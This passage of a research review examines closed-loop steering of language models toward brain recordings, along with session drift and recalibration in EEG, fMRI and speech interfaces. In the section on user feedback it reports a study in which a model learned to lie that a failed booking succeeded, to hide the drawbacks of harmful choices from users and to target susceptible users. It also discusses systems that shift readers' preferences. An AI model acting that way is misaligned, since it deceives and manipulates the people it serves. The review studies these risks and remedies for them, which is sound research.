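Three new participants read the selected sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Their average response was 85.7% higher to drive sentences than to the original sentences, and 97.5% lower to suppress sentences. These percentages are large partly because the average response to an ordinary sentence is small compared with the variation between sentences. The differences were 0.27 standard deviations for drive sentences and 0.29 for suppress sentences. When four more people read the sentences in blocks of one type, responses were 12.9% higher to drive sentences and 56.6% lower to suppress sentences. The samples were small, but the predictions held for new people and new sentences.

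The results include a real counterpart to the reliability example. Predictions from the same encoding model correlated at 0.30 with the new participants' responses to the original sentences, and at 0.43 when Tuckute and colleagues included the selected ones. The ceiling rose from 0.39 to 0.62 because the selected sentences had more extreme predicted responses, which stood out more from the noise. Judged by the raw correlation alone, the encoding model would seem to have done better on the wider set of sentences, but its score as a share of the ceiling fell from 76.9% to 69.4%.

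The sentences that activated the language network most included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Buy sell signals remains a particular.", which few people would want an assistant to write. A typical sentence chosen to suppress the response was "We were sitting on the couch." Among the original sentences, those that people rated as less grammatical or less plausible tended to produce stronger responses, with correlations of roughly −0.3 to −0.4. But responses are low for near-gibberish such as "LG'll obj you back suggested Git.", according to a plain-language account of the study, also titled *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. A system that maximized the network's response would therefore favour text that is odd but still recognizable as English.

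Tuckute and colleagues also tried editing sentences to raise or lower the predicted response, instead of searching for existing ones. In an exploratory test on only two participants, the edited drive sentences raised the response by 57%, but the edited suppress sentences did not lower it. They think the edits often produced something like a list of words, which the encoding model had not encountered in training. This looks like an extremal Goodhart effect, since editing the suppress sentences lowered the predicted response but not the actual one.

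Tuckute and colleagues ran an open-loop experiment in the sense used here, although they describe testing their predictions on new people as closing the loop. They chose every sentence in advance, so nobody's live response affected which sentence came next. They also optimized the strength of a response, not its similarity to a model's activations. They showed that text can change the neural response, which is only one of the conditions for the closed-loop failure.

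In similar, earlier work on vision, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to synthesize images that changed activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. *MindPilot* (2026) adds feedback, using a person's EEG to refine generated images step by step until they produce a desired brain response. That system is meant to change the person's response, whereas the change would be a side effect in a system meant to make a model more human-like.

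### Why optimization might favour changing the reader

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by making their tastes easier to predict. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads drivers to brake, preventing the predicted crash.

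They tested for the problem with a simple prediction task. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Suppose both variances are normally 1. Predicting zero every time gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for B raises the error on B to 1.25 but cuts the error on A to zero, for a total of 1.25. The learner's total error falls, even though it predicts B less accurately, because its own predictions have made A easier to predict.

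Ordinary training did not produce this strategy, because each update depends only on the error at the current step. The strategy often emerged when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A researcher could accidentally create such a loop in a steering study by running each steering setting for an hour with one reader and keeping the settings with the highest average scores. A setting that makes the reader more predictable in the first ten minutes has an advantage for the remaining fifty, so it is more likely to be kept, even though no steering step is chosen for its effect on later scores.

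Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, so it doesn't measure how easily real people's interests change. Still, the result shows that changing the training method can increase the drift even when the measure of success stays the same.

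Changing a person can also change what that person wants, so the difficulty goes beyond prediction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system's actions affect the preferences by which people judge it. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first push scores −100 points under Bob's original preferences. Afterwards Bob enjoys conspiracy content, so each further item scores +100. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore influence him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead.

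A live neural target could create an incentive to change the reader, because the system computes each new score from the reader's current neural response. If a few alarming messages made a reader anxious, and anxious readers responded more predictably, later gains in the score could make up for an early loss.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Experiments with simulated users provide evidence that language models can learn such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, and the model learned to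 claim that the booking had succeeded.

That model exploited what users could not see, without changing their preferences. Another setting is closer to closed-loop shift. In it, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful thing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

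The behaviour could also be selective. When only 2% of users in a simulated therapy setting rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. A closed-loop neural system might likewise influence only its most responsive readers, and averaging over all readers could hide the effect.

Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

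The experiments involved no real users. Ratings also differ from neural responses, which are noisier and give a model less information about what works. The experiments support the claim that language models can learn to influence the source of their feedback, but they don't show how easily this would happen with brain recordings.

### An image generator guided by EEG

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop system for people who cannot easily speak or type. The researchers recorded EEG from ten healthy volunteers, who each judged whether 130 generated images were satisfactory. They then trained a classifier to predict each judgement from two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the volunteer pressed a button. It was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers excluded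 trials with inconsistent judgements, so accuracy may be lower when people have mixed feelings.

When the system is running, it shows the person an image and estimates from their EEG whether they are satisfied. If they seem satisfied, it stops. Otherwise, a second model compares the image with the original request, rewrites the prompt, and has the generator try again, up to five times. The EEG determines only whether to continue, and the models' weights do not change.

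The share of satisfactory images rose for all seven image generators that Zhang and colleagues tested. It went from 64.8% to 92.4% for GPT-4o and from 3.3% to 27.6% for Stable Diffusion XL. Five people judged the results, so the final measure did not depend on the EEG classifier. However, an appendix lists a success rate of only about 70% to 75% for the strongest generators, which conflicts with the main results.

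It is also unclear how much the EEG contributed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over successive rounds shows that the EEG consistently guided the process, but rewriting the prompt after inspecting each image could produce the same pattern without the EEG. They report no comparison with a system that always ran all five rounds, or with one that used shuffled EEG to decide when to stop.

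The study did not test whether the system changed people's responses. Viewers might lower their standards after four bad images, or their EEG might change as they got tired. An automatic measure of how well GPT-4o's images fitted the request rose from 55.1 to 62.9, which suggests that the images themselves improved. A follow-up could test whether the viewers also changed by asking people who had not seen the earlier attempts to rate the final images. If they gave lower ratings than the original viewers, that would suggest that repeated viewing had lowered the original viewers' standards.

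Repeated checking can also cause a simpler error. If the classifier wrongly accepts 20% of unsatisfactory images, and its errors are independent, it has a 67% chance of accepting at least one of five such images (1 − 0.8⁵). This is a regressional Goodhart effect, because the system stops at whichever image gets a favourable error, even if the person has not changed.

### What a test would have to measure

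No study appears to have observed this closed-loop failure with a neural similarity target. Even Zhang and colleagues' live system used EEG to estimate satisfaction, not to match a model's activations to brain activity. The failure is therefore a prediction from separate findings, and nobody knows how large it would be.

A researcher could detect the text's brief effect on the reader by giving the final texts to the unsteered model and scoring its match to the reader's responses to them. Suppose the steered model's score rose from 0.30 to 0.48 over a session. If the unsteered model scored 0.46 on the final texts, nearly all of the gain would have come from the text's effect on the reader. If it still scored 0.30, the steering would have improved the match itself.

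To detect a lasting effect, a researcher would need a fixed set of test passages that the steering never uses. Participants would read them before and after the session, and the unsteered model would predict their neural responses both times. If its predictions were more accurate after the session, that would suggest the participants had changed. Since responses also drift when no model is involved, a control group would need to spend the same time reading text from the unsteered model.

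### Remedies and their limits

Using only recordings made before the session as the target removes the direct reward for changing the reader, but those recordings don't include responses to text the model writes during the session. Freezing the encoding model isn't enough either, because the reader's live responses can still move toward its predictions.

A fixed target can also become outdated. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that serves only a person's initial preferences may entrench them. In their example, if Bob were a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Similarly, a model steered toward old recordings of an anxious reader could keep writing for an anxious reader after the anxiety had passed.

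Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person changes with the system to how they would have changed without it. This is a fairer standard than requiring people to stay the same, because they learn, tire and change their minds anyway. It requires a good estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. A control group can provide that estimate for an average reader but not for a particular one.

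With such a baseline, a researcher could penalize induced change directly by optimizing

S − βD

where S is the neural score, D is how much more the reader's responses to the test passages changed than the control group's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The system would then give up a gain in S if it required too large a change in the reader. The drawback is that D becomes part of what the system optimizes. A system could keep responses to the test passages stable while changing responses to everything else, so the researcher would need another set of passages for the final evaluation.

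The penalty could also block changes that readers want, such as the way a good explanation affects how they read the next paragraph. Carroll and colleagues examined a strict version that allows no departure from how the person would have changed anyway. In most of their examples, the only acceptable system was one that did nothing. Making the model plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately.

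Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner between environments so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. The method worked in their simple tests but failed in the simulated news recommender. A steering study could apply it by assigning each reader a different setting every few minutes, but it would not suit a system meant to adapt to one person.

Consent can settle which changes are acceptable, but its timing matters. Bob would approve of the conspiracy content after the system had changed him, so his later approval is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter standard, under which the person must rate the system at least as highly as having no system under every set of preferences they could come to have. Helping someone calm down might meet this standard if they would welcome the help both before and after. If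 a person's possible preferences conflict strongly, doing nothing may again be the only option.

Researchers could tell participants beforehand which responses the system will try to change, let them stop at any time, and ask again some days later whether they approve. This is harder for the people Zhang and colleagues hope to help, who may be unable to object in words. If the EEG classifier were their only means of communication, a system that learned to produce a satisfied signal would also take away their way of refusing. They would need a separate way to stop the system, such as an eye movement, that it does not optimize.

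## Drift between recording sessions and differences between people

A reader's neural responses also change for reasons unrelated to a language model's outputs. Someone who returns for a second scan a week later will lie in a slightly different position, may have slept badly, and may have neurons that respond a little differently to the same words. The resulting change in the relation between a stimulus and the recorded response is called session drift, and it can make an encoding model fitted in the first session inaccurate by the second. Even without drift, an encoding model fitted to one person may be wrong for another.

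### Where drift comes from

Some drift comes from the instrument. An EEG cap sits in a slightly different place each time, and implanted electrodes shift within the tissue. *ALIGN* (Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes in the electrodes' electrical resistance and in which neurons they pick up.

The person's state also changes with tiredness, attention and learning. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of brain–computer interfaces for speech, points out that attempting to speak and imagining speech can produce signals of different strength and structure. A user who switches between the two can therefore change the recording.

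The neural code can also change slowly, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, researchers imaged neurons in 12 mice about once a week for five to seven weeks. The mice saw the same film each time, but the neurons' responses drifted. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* confirms earlier findings of drift in recordings that followed the same mouse neurons over three sessions.

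A baseline shift between recording sessions doesn't affect a brain score, because it adds the same amount to the response to every text. A change in tuning lowers the score because it alters which texts produce a strong response.

### How steering enlarges the error

Drift makes an old encoding model less accurate whether or not anyone optimizes its predictions, so it is not itself a Goodhart effect. But steering makes the model's errors, which would otherwise vary from text to text, always fall in the same direction.

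Let w be the old encoding model's weights for a voxel and v the weights that would be correct today, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. For a text with activations h, measured from their average, the old model's error is (w − v)·h. This is positive for some texts and negative for others, and averages zero. Steering adds αw to the activations, so the error becomes

(w − v)·h + α(1 − cos θ)

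The second term is the same for every text and grows with the step size. Suppose θ is 60° and the activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The random part of the error has a standard deviation of 1, and the second term is 0.5α. At α = 10, the old model predicts that the response will rise by 10, but it would actually rise by 5. The step also moves the activations 8.7 units in a direction that no longer affects this voxel but may well affect the text.

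Averaging over more texts reduces the random part of the error but not the constant part. Recomputing the direction at every step with the same old weights doesn't reduce the constant part either.

### Baseline shifts in human visual cortex

In *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, Roth and Merriam (2023) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs over 30 sessions spread across many months. For each session, they fitted an encoding model that predicted a voxel's response from the orientation and fineness of the image's detail. They tested each model on all the other sessions.

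In all eight people, the models explained less variance as the number of sessions between fitting and testing grew (r = −0.17), but the correlation between predicted and actual responses did not fall (r = 0.04). The decline disappeared when Roth and Merriam subtracted each voxel's average response for the session. These results suggest that the voxels' baseline responses shifted, not their tuning. Worsening signal quality is an unlikely cause, because models still predicted the next session about as well at the end of the experiment as at the start.

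Responses shifted up in some voxels and down in others, so the pattern of activity for any one image gradually changed. The relations between images did not change, so two images that produced similar patterns in an early session still did so in later ones.

Roth and Merriam could not identify the cause. The participants were doing a memory task, so they may have learned something that altered their responses. They may also have become less aroused as they got used to the scanner, or the changes may have been random.

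Baseline shifts leave an ordinary brain score intact, but they could distort a similarity measure like that of Xiao and colleagues. Suppose two voxels respond to a text with values of 2 and 1. If the first voxel's baseline falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, the same text gives 1 and 2, and the cosine between the old and new patterns is 0.8. Steering toward the new pattern would change the model even though the person still distinguishes texts in the same way. Subtracting each voxel's session average would prevent this.

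The result may not hold for language, because the primary visual cortex handles an early stage of vision. A voxel also pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so changes in the tuning of individual neurons could cancel out.

### Losses between EEG sessions

EEG recordings differ clearly from session to session. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) analysed ten sessions in which one person produced inner speech. Trials from the same session resembled each other more than trials from other sessions, and the first session was quite unlike the rest.

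It is less clear how much this drift reduces accuracy. *EEG-MFTNet* (2026) tested a decoder of imagined movements on four later sessions, and its average accuracy was 58.4%, 57.2%, 61.0% and 58.8%. Accuracy did not decline steadily, and it varied much more between people than between sessions. Some participants stayed above 90% throughout, others stayed below 55%, and at least one varied widely from session to session.

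*Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) compared two ways of testing a decoder on the person it was trained on. One mixed data from all sessions, while the other held out a whole session, run or block. Mixing raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Only one of the three datasets was tested on a held-out session, and the effect there was inconsistent. With one set of features, accuracy was higher on the held-out session (27.9%) than with mixed data (26.0%), and with the other it was about the same (25.1% and 25.4%). Accuracy was low in every condition, so it had little room to fall.

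A researcher must also separate drift from the effect of the text, because people usually read different passages on different days. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) uses EEG from a participant who read one continuous text over many sittings. Some neighbouring passages were read in the same sitting, and others were separated by a break of a day or more. A signal shared by neighbouring passages should persist across the break if it comes from the text and largely disappear if it comes from the session.

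### How often speech interfaces need recalibration

The best long-term evidence about drift comes from brain–computer interfaces that let paralysed people speak or move a cursor. These interfaces use decoders, which predict words or movements from neural activity, the reverse of what encoding models do. Recalibrating a decoder means refitting it to recent recordings.

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured an angle like θ directly in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. They analysed 73 sessions over five years in which a man used electrodes implanted in his motor cortex to move a cursor, and fitted a linear decoder to each session. Within a session, the decoder weights had a median cosine of about 0.75, or an angle of 41°. After one to two weeks, the angle was 71°, and the share of variance a decoder explained had fallen from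 0.39 to 0.21. Baselines also shifted, which biased cursor speed by up to 79% of the user's maximum effort, enough to make control almost impossible without correction.

Speech decoders also become less accurate over time. In *Decoding the decoder*, Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026) trained a decoder on 21 days of recordings and tested it on the next three recording days, using the calibration from day 21. After they adjusted for the smaller training set, its error rates were about 6 percentage points higher than those of a decoder trained on all 24 days. The difference grew to between 10 and 13 points as the gap between training and testing lengthened.

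Frequent small updates can keep such a system accurate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) who used a speech interface at home for 19 months. An earlier report on him, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, covered eight months. The system recalibrated continuously in the background, and he read 0 to 20 prompted sentences at the start of each day. In formal tests, it decoded more than 99% of words correctly when he attempted to speak aloud.

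His neural signals were also fairly stable. Card and colleagues measured how much each electrode's signal changed between rest and speech. On three of the four implants, the patterns across electrodes on days more than 18 months apart had a cosine similarity above 0.6. This shows that the same electrodes remained active during speech, but not that they distinguished between words in the same way.

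Electrodes on the surface of the brain may need less recalibration. Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, reported three months of use without recalibration. Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026), in *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, followed one person for 25 months as he repeated 12 syllables. A decoder trained on months 1 to 6 averaged 55.7% accuracy on later data, compared with 8.3% for guessing, but its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points over the 554 days of testing. A decoder trained on months 7 to 11 averaged 65.9% and showed no significant decline up to month 25. The signal apparently took several months to stabilize after surgery.

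Most of these results come from single participants, and all concern attempted movement or speech. The neural targets for language models come mainly from people reading and listening, usually without implants, so drift rates could be quite different.

### A separate probe for each reader

A March 2026 study by Subramanian and colleagues addresses differences between people. It used data from 30 readers in ZuCo, the EEG and eye-tracking dataset that Short and colleagues also used. The data cover 594 different sentences and 196,162 readings of individual words. For each word, they include the strength of the EEG signal in eight frequency bands, averaged over 105 electrodes.

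Subramanian and colleagues passed the sentences through Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model whose weights they left unchanged, and compressed its activations to 50 numbers per word. They fitted a ridge regression, or probe, for each reader and a shared probe for all 30 readers. They tested the probes on sentences left out of the fitting.

For EEG, the personal probes had their largest advantage over the shared probe in the band the researchers call high gamma, 40 to 49.5 cycles per second. At layer 24 of 28, the personal probes' predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.183 with the actual signal, compared with 0.020 for the shared probe. When the researchers scrambled which response belonged to which word, the correlation fell to 0.001. Results were similar with Llama 3.1 8B (0.196 and 0.012).

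Simple properties of words explain only part of the gap between the personal and shared probes. After Subramanian and colleagues removed the effects of word length, frequency, position and surprisal, the personal probes still scored 0.169 and the shared probe 0.057. The two kinds of probe scored about the same on the number of times a reader looked at a word, which depends mostly on the text (0.234 and 0.231).

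The abstract also describes the personal directions as stable over time and specific to each reader, but the evidence is from pupil size, which is not a neural response. A probe predicted its own reader's pupil size with a correlation of 0.369 and other readers' with 0.143. The 0.369 figure is probably too high, because the same kind of probe scored only 0.261 on held-out sentences.

To test stability, the researchers fitted one probe to the first half of each reader's session and another to the second half. The two sets of weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.824. Because the equipment was the same and the reader had less time to change than between sessions, this result can't show that a direction would last until the next day. There is no corresponding figure for high gamma.

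### What a cosine of 0.824 means for steering

If two directions have a cosine of 0.824, a step of length 1 along the first moves the activations 0.82 along the second. It also moves them

√(1 − 0.824²) ≈ 0.57

at right angles to it. Someone who steered with the direction from the first half of the session would achieve most of the intended movement by the standard of the second half, with a sizeable sideways movement as well. Between two different readers, the average cosine was 0.351, so a unit step would move 0.35 along the other reader's direction and 0.94 off it.

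Not all of the 0.57 has to be drift. Each half contains a limited number of words, so each probe is a noisy estimate. Suppose that the true direction d stayed the same and has length 1, and that the two estimates are d plus independent noise with an average squared length of n. In a space with many dimensions, the noise is nearly at right angles to d and to the noise in the other estimate, so the cosine between the estimates is about

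1 / (1 + n)

If there were no drift, a cosine of 0.824 would then require n ≈ 0.21. Each estimate would have a cosine of about 0.91 with the true direction, closer than the estimates are to each other.

Splitting the sentences at random would help separate noise from drift. If random halves also gave 0.824, there would be no sign of drift within the session. If they gave 0.95, the lower figure for the first and second halves would suggest that something had changed. The ridge penalty also pulls both estimates toward the directions in which the activations vary most, which can inflate their similarity.

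The same correction applies to the cursor decoders. An angle of 71° corresponds to a cosine of 0.33, but decoders from the same session had a cosine of only 0.75. If noise accounts for the whole difference within a session and is equally large between sessions, the true cosine after one to two weeks is about 0.33 / 0.75 = 0.43, or 64°, so most of the change would still be real.

### Group averages and personal targets

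People's EEG differs enough to identify them. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites a neural network that correctly identified which of 40 people had produced a recording 62.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A target based on a group average can therefore fail to match anyone in the group. If half of a group respond more strongly to emotional words and the other half less strongly, the average shows no effect of emotion, although every member has one.

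The size of this problem depends on how the researcher combines people. In the pupil data, the shared probe's direction had an average cosine of 0.228 with the personal directions. If 30 directions of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.351 with each other, their mean has a cosine of about 0.61 with a typical member of the group and about 0.58 with a similar reader who was left out. The shared probe was a much worse summary of the group than an average of the personal directions would have been.

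One possible reason is that readers with large or variable signals have more influence on a pooled regression, unless the researcher first puts everyone's signals on the same scale. If the same applies to high gamma, the contrast between 0.183 and 0.020 makes group targets look worse than they are.

A personal target avoids this mismatch but rests on less data, about 5,000 words per reader in the study. More recording would reduce the resulting noise, but it cannot make a group target fit someone who differs from the group. A personal target also picks up habits such as blinking at the end of a line, which averaging over many people would weaken.

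A researcher could start with the group direction and shift toward the personal one as recordings accumulate. This should work if people share part of the relation between text and response. Schwartz and colleagues found that a BERT tuned on one person also predicted others better, which suggests that they do. The test for steering is whether a reader's own direction improves the output for them more than another reader's does. Subramanian and colleagues propose steering with the personal directions as a next step.

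### Refitting without confirming old errors

Recalibrating a system to correct for drift can make errors worse when the system learns from its own guesses. Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues tested a speech decoder that updated itself after every sentence. A language model turned the decoder's output into a plausible sentence, and the decoder then trained on that sentence as if it were correct. The researchers compared an ordinary decoder with ALIGN, which they had trained to ignore differences between sessions. The table shows the share of words each got wrong.

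| Days since last training on correct sentences | Ordinary decoder | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| 84 | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| 86 | 99.1% | 71.8% |

By day 71, about half of the ordinary decoder's words were already wrong, so it was training largely on mistakes. Starting from a more accurate decoder slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Self-correction can succeed when the user supplies new information. Wilson and colleagues inferred which target a person was aiming for from the cursor's whole path, including the person's corrections, and used this to refit the decoder. In a simulation of 60 days with daily updates, reaching a target took 1.5 seconds, the same as with known targets, compared with 9.6 seconds for a decoder that was never refitted. Errors accumulated with a method that only matched the overall pattern of each day's activity to that of the day before. The inference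 method also outperformed the alternatives over most of a month of real use.

Speech interfaces can get the information from prompts or the user's approval. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that reliable approval can reduce the need for separate calibration. Card and colleagues trained on prompted sentences and sentences the user had confirmed, held out about a third of new sentences, and kept an update only if it improved performance on held-out data.

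An encoding model has an advantage here because the researcher always knows which text the person read, but refitting it only on steered texts can leave the steering direction wrong. Suppose a reader's response once depended equally on how vivid a text was (a) and how long its words were (b), so the old weights are (1, 1). The response now depends only on vividness, so the correct weights are (1, 0). Steering along (1, 1) at various strengths produces texts in which a and b rise and fall together. If a = b in every text, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) predict the responses equally well. Ridge regression selects (0.5, 0.5) because its squared weights have a smaller sum. These weights point in the same direction as the old ones, so steering with the refitted model would keep lengthening the words even though its predictions for steered texts looked perfect.

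Refitting on ordinary texts, in which vividness and word length vary separately, would recover (1, 0). Each session could therefore begin with a few unsteered passages. These should be new each time, because responses to a passage change with repetition. Roth and Merriam avoided most of this problem by comparing encoding models fitted in different sessions instead of comparing repeated responses to the same images.

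The researcher could then compare the new weights with the old ones. Fitting weights separately to random halves of one session would show how much noise alone makes them differ. If only the baselines have moved, subtracting each session's average is enough. If the angle between the old and new weights is well beyond what noise produces, the researcher should stop using the old direction and collect enough new data to replace it. That data can include steered texts, which show how the person responds in the range that steering reaches, but it must also include ordinary texts, which can reveal an error in the direction.
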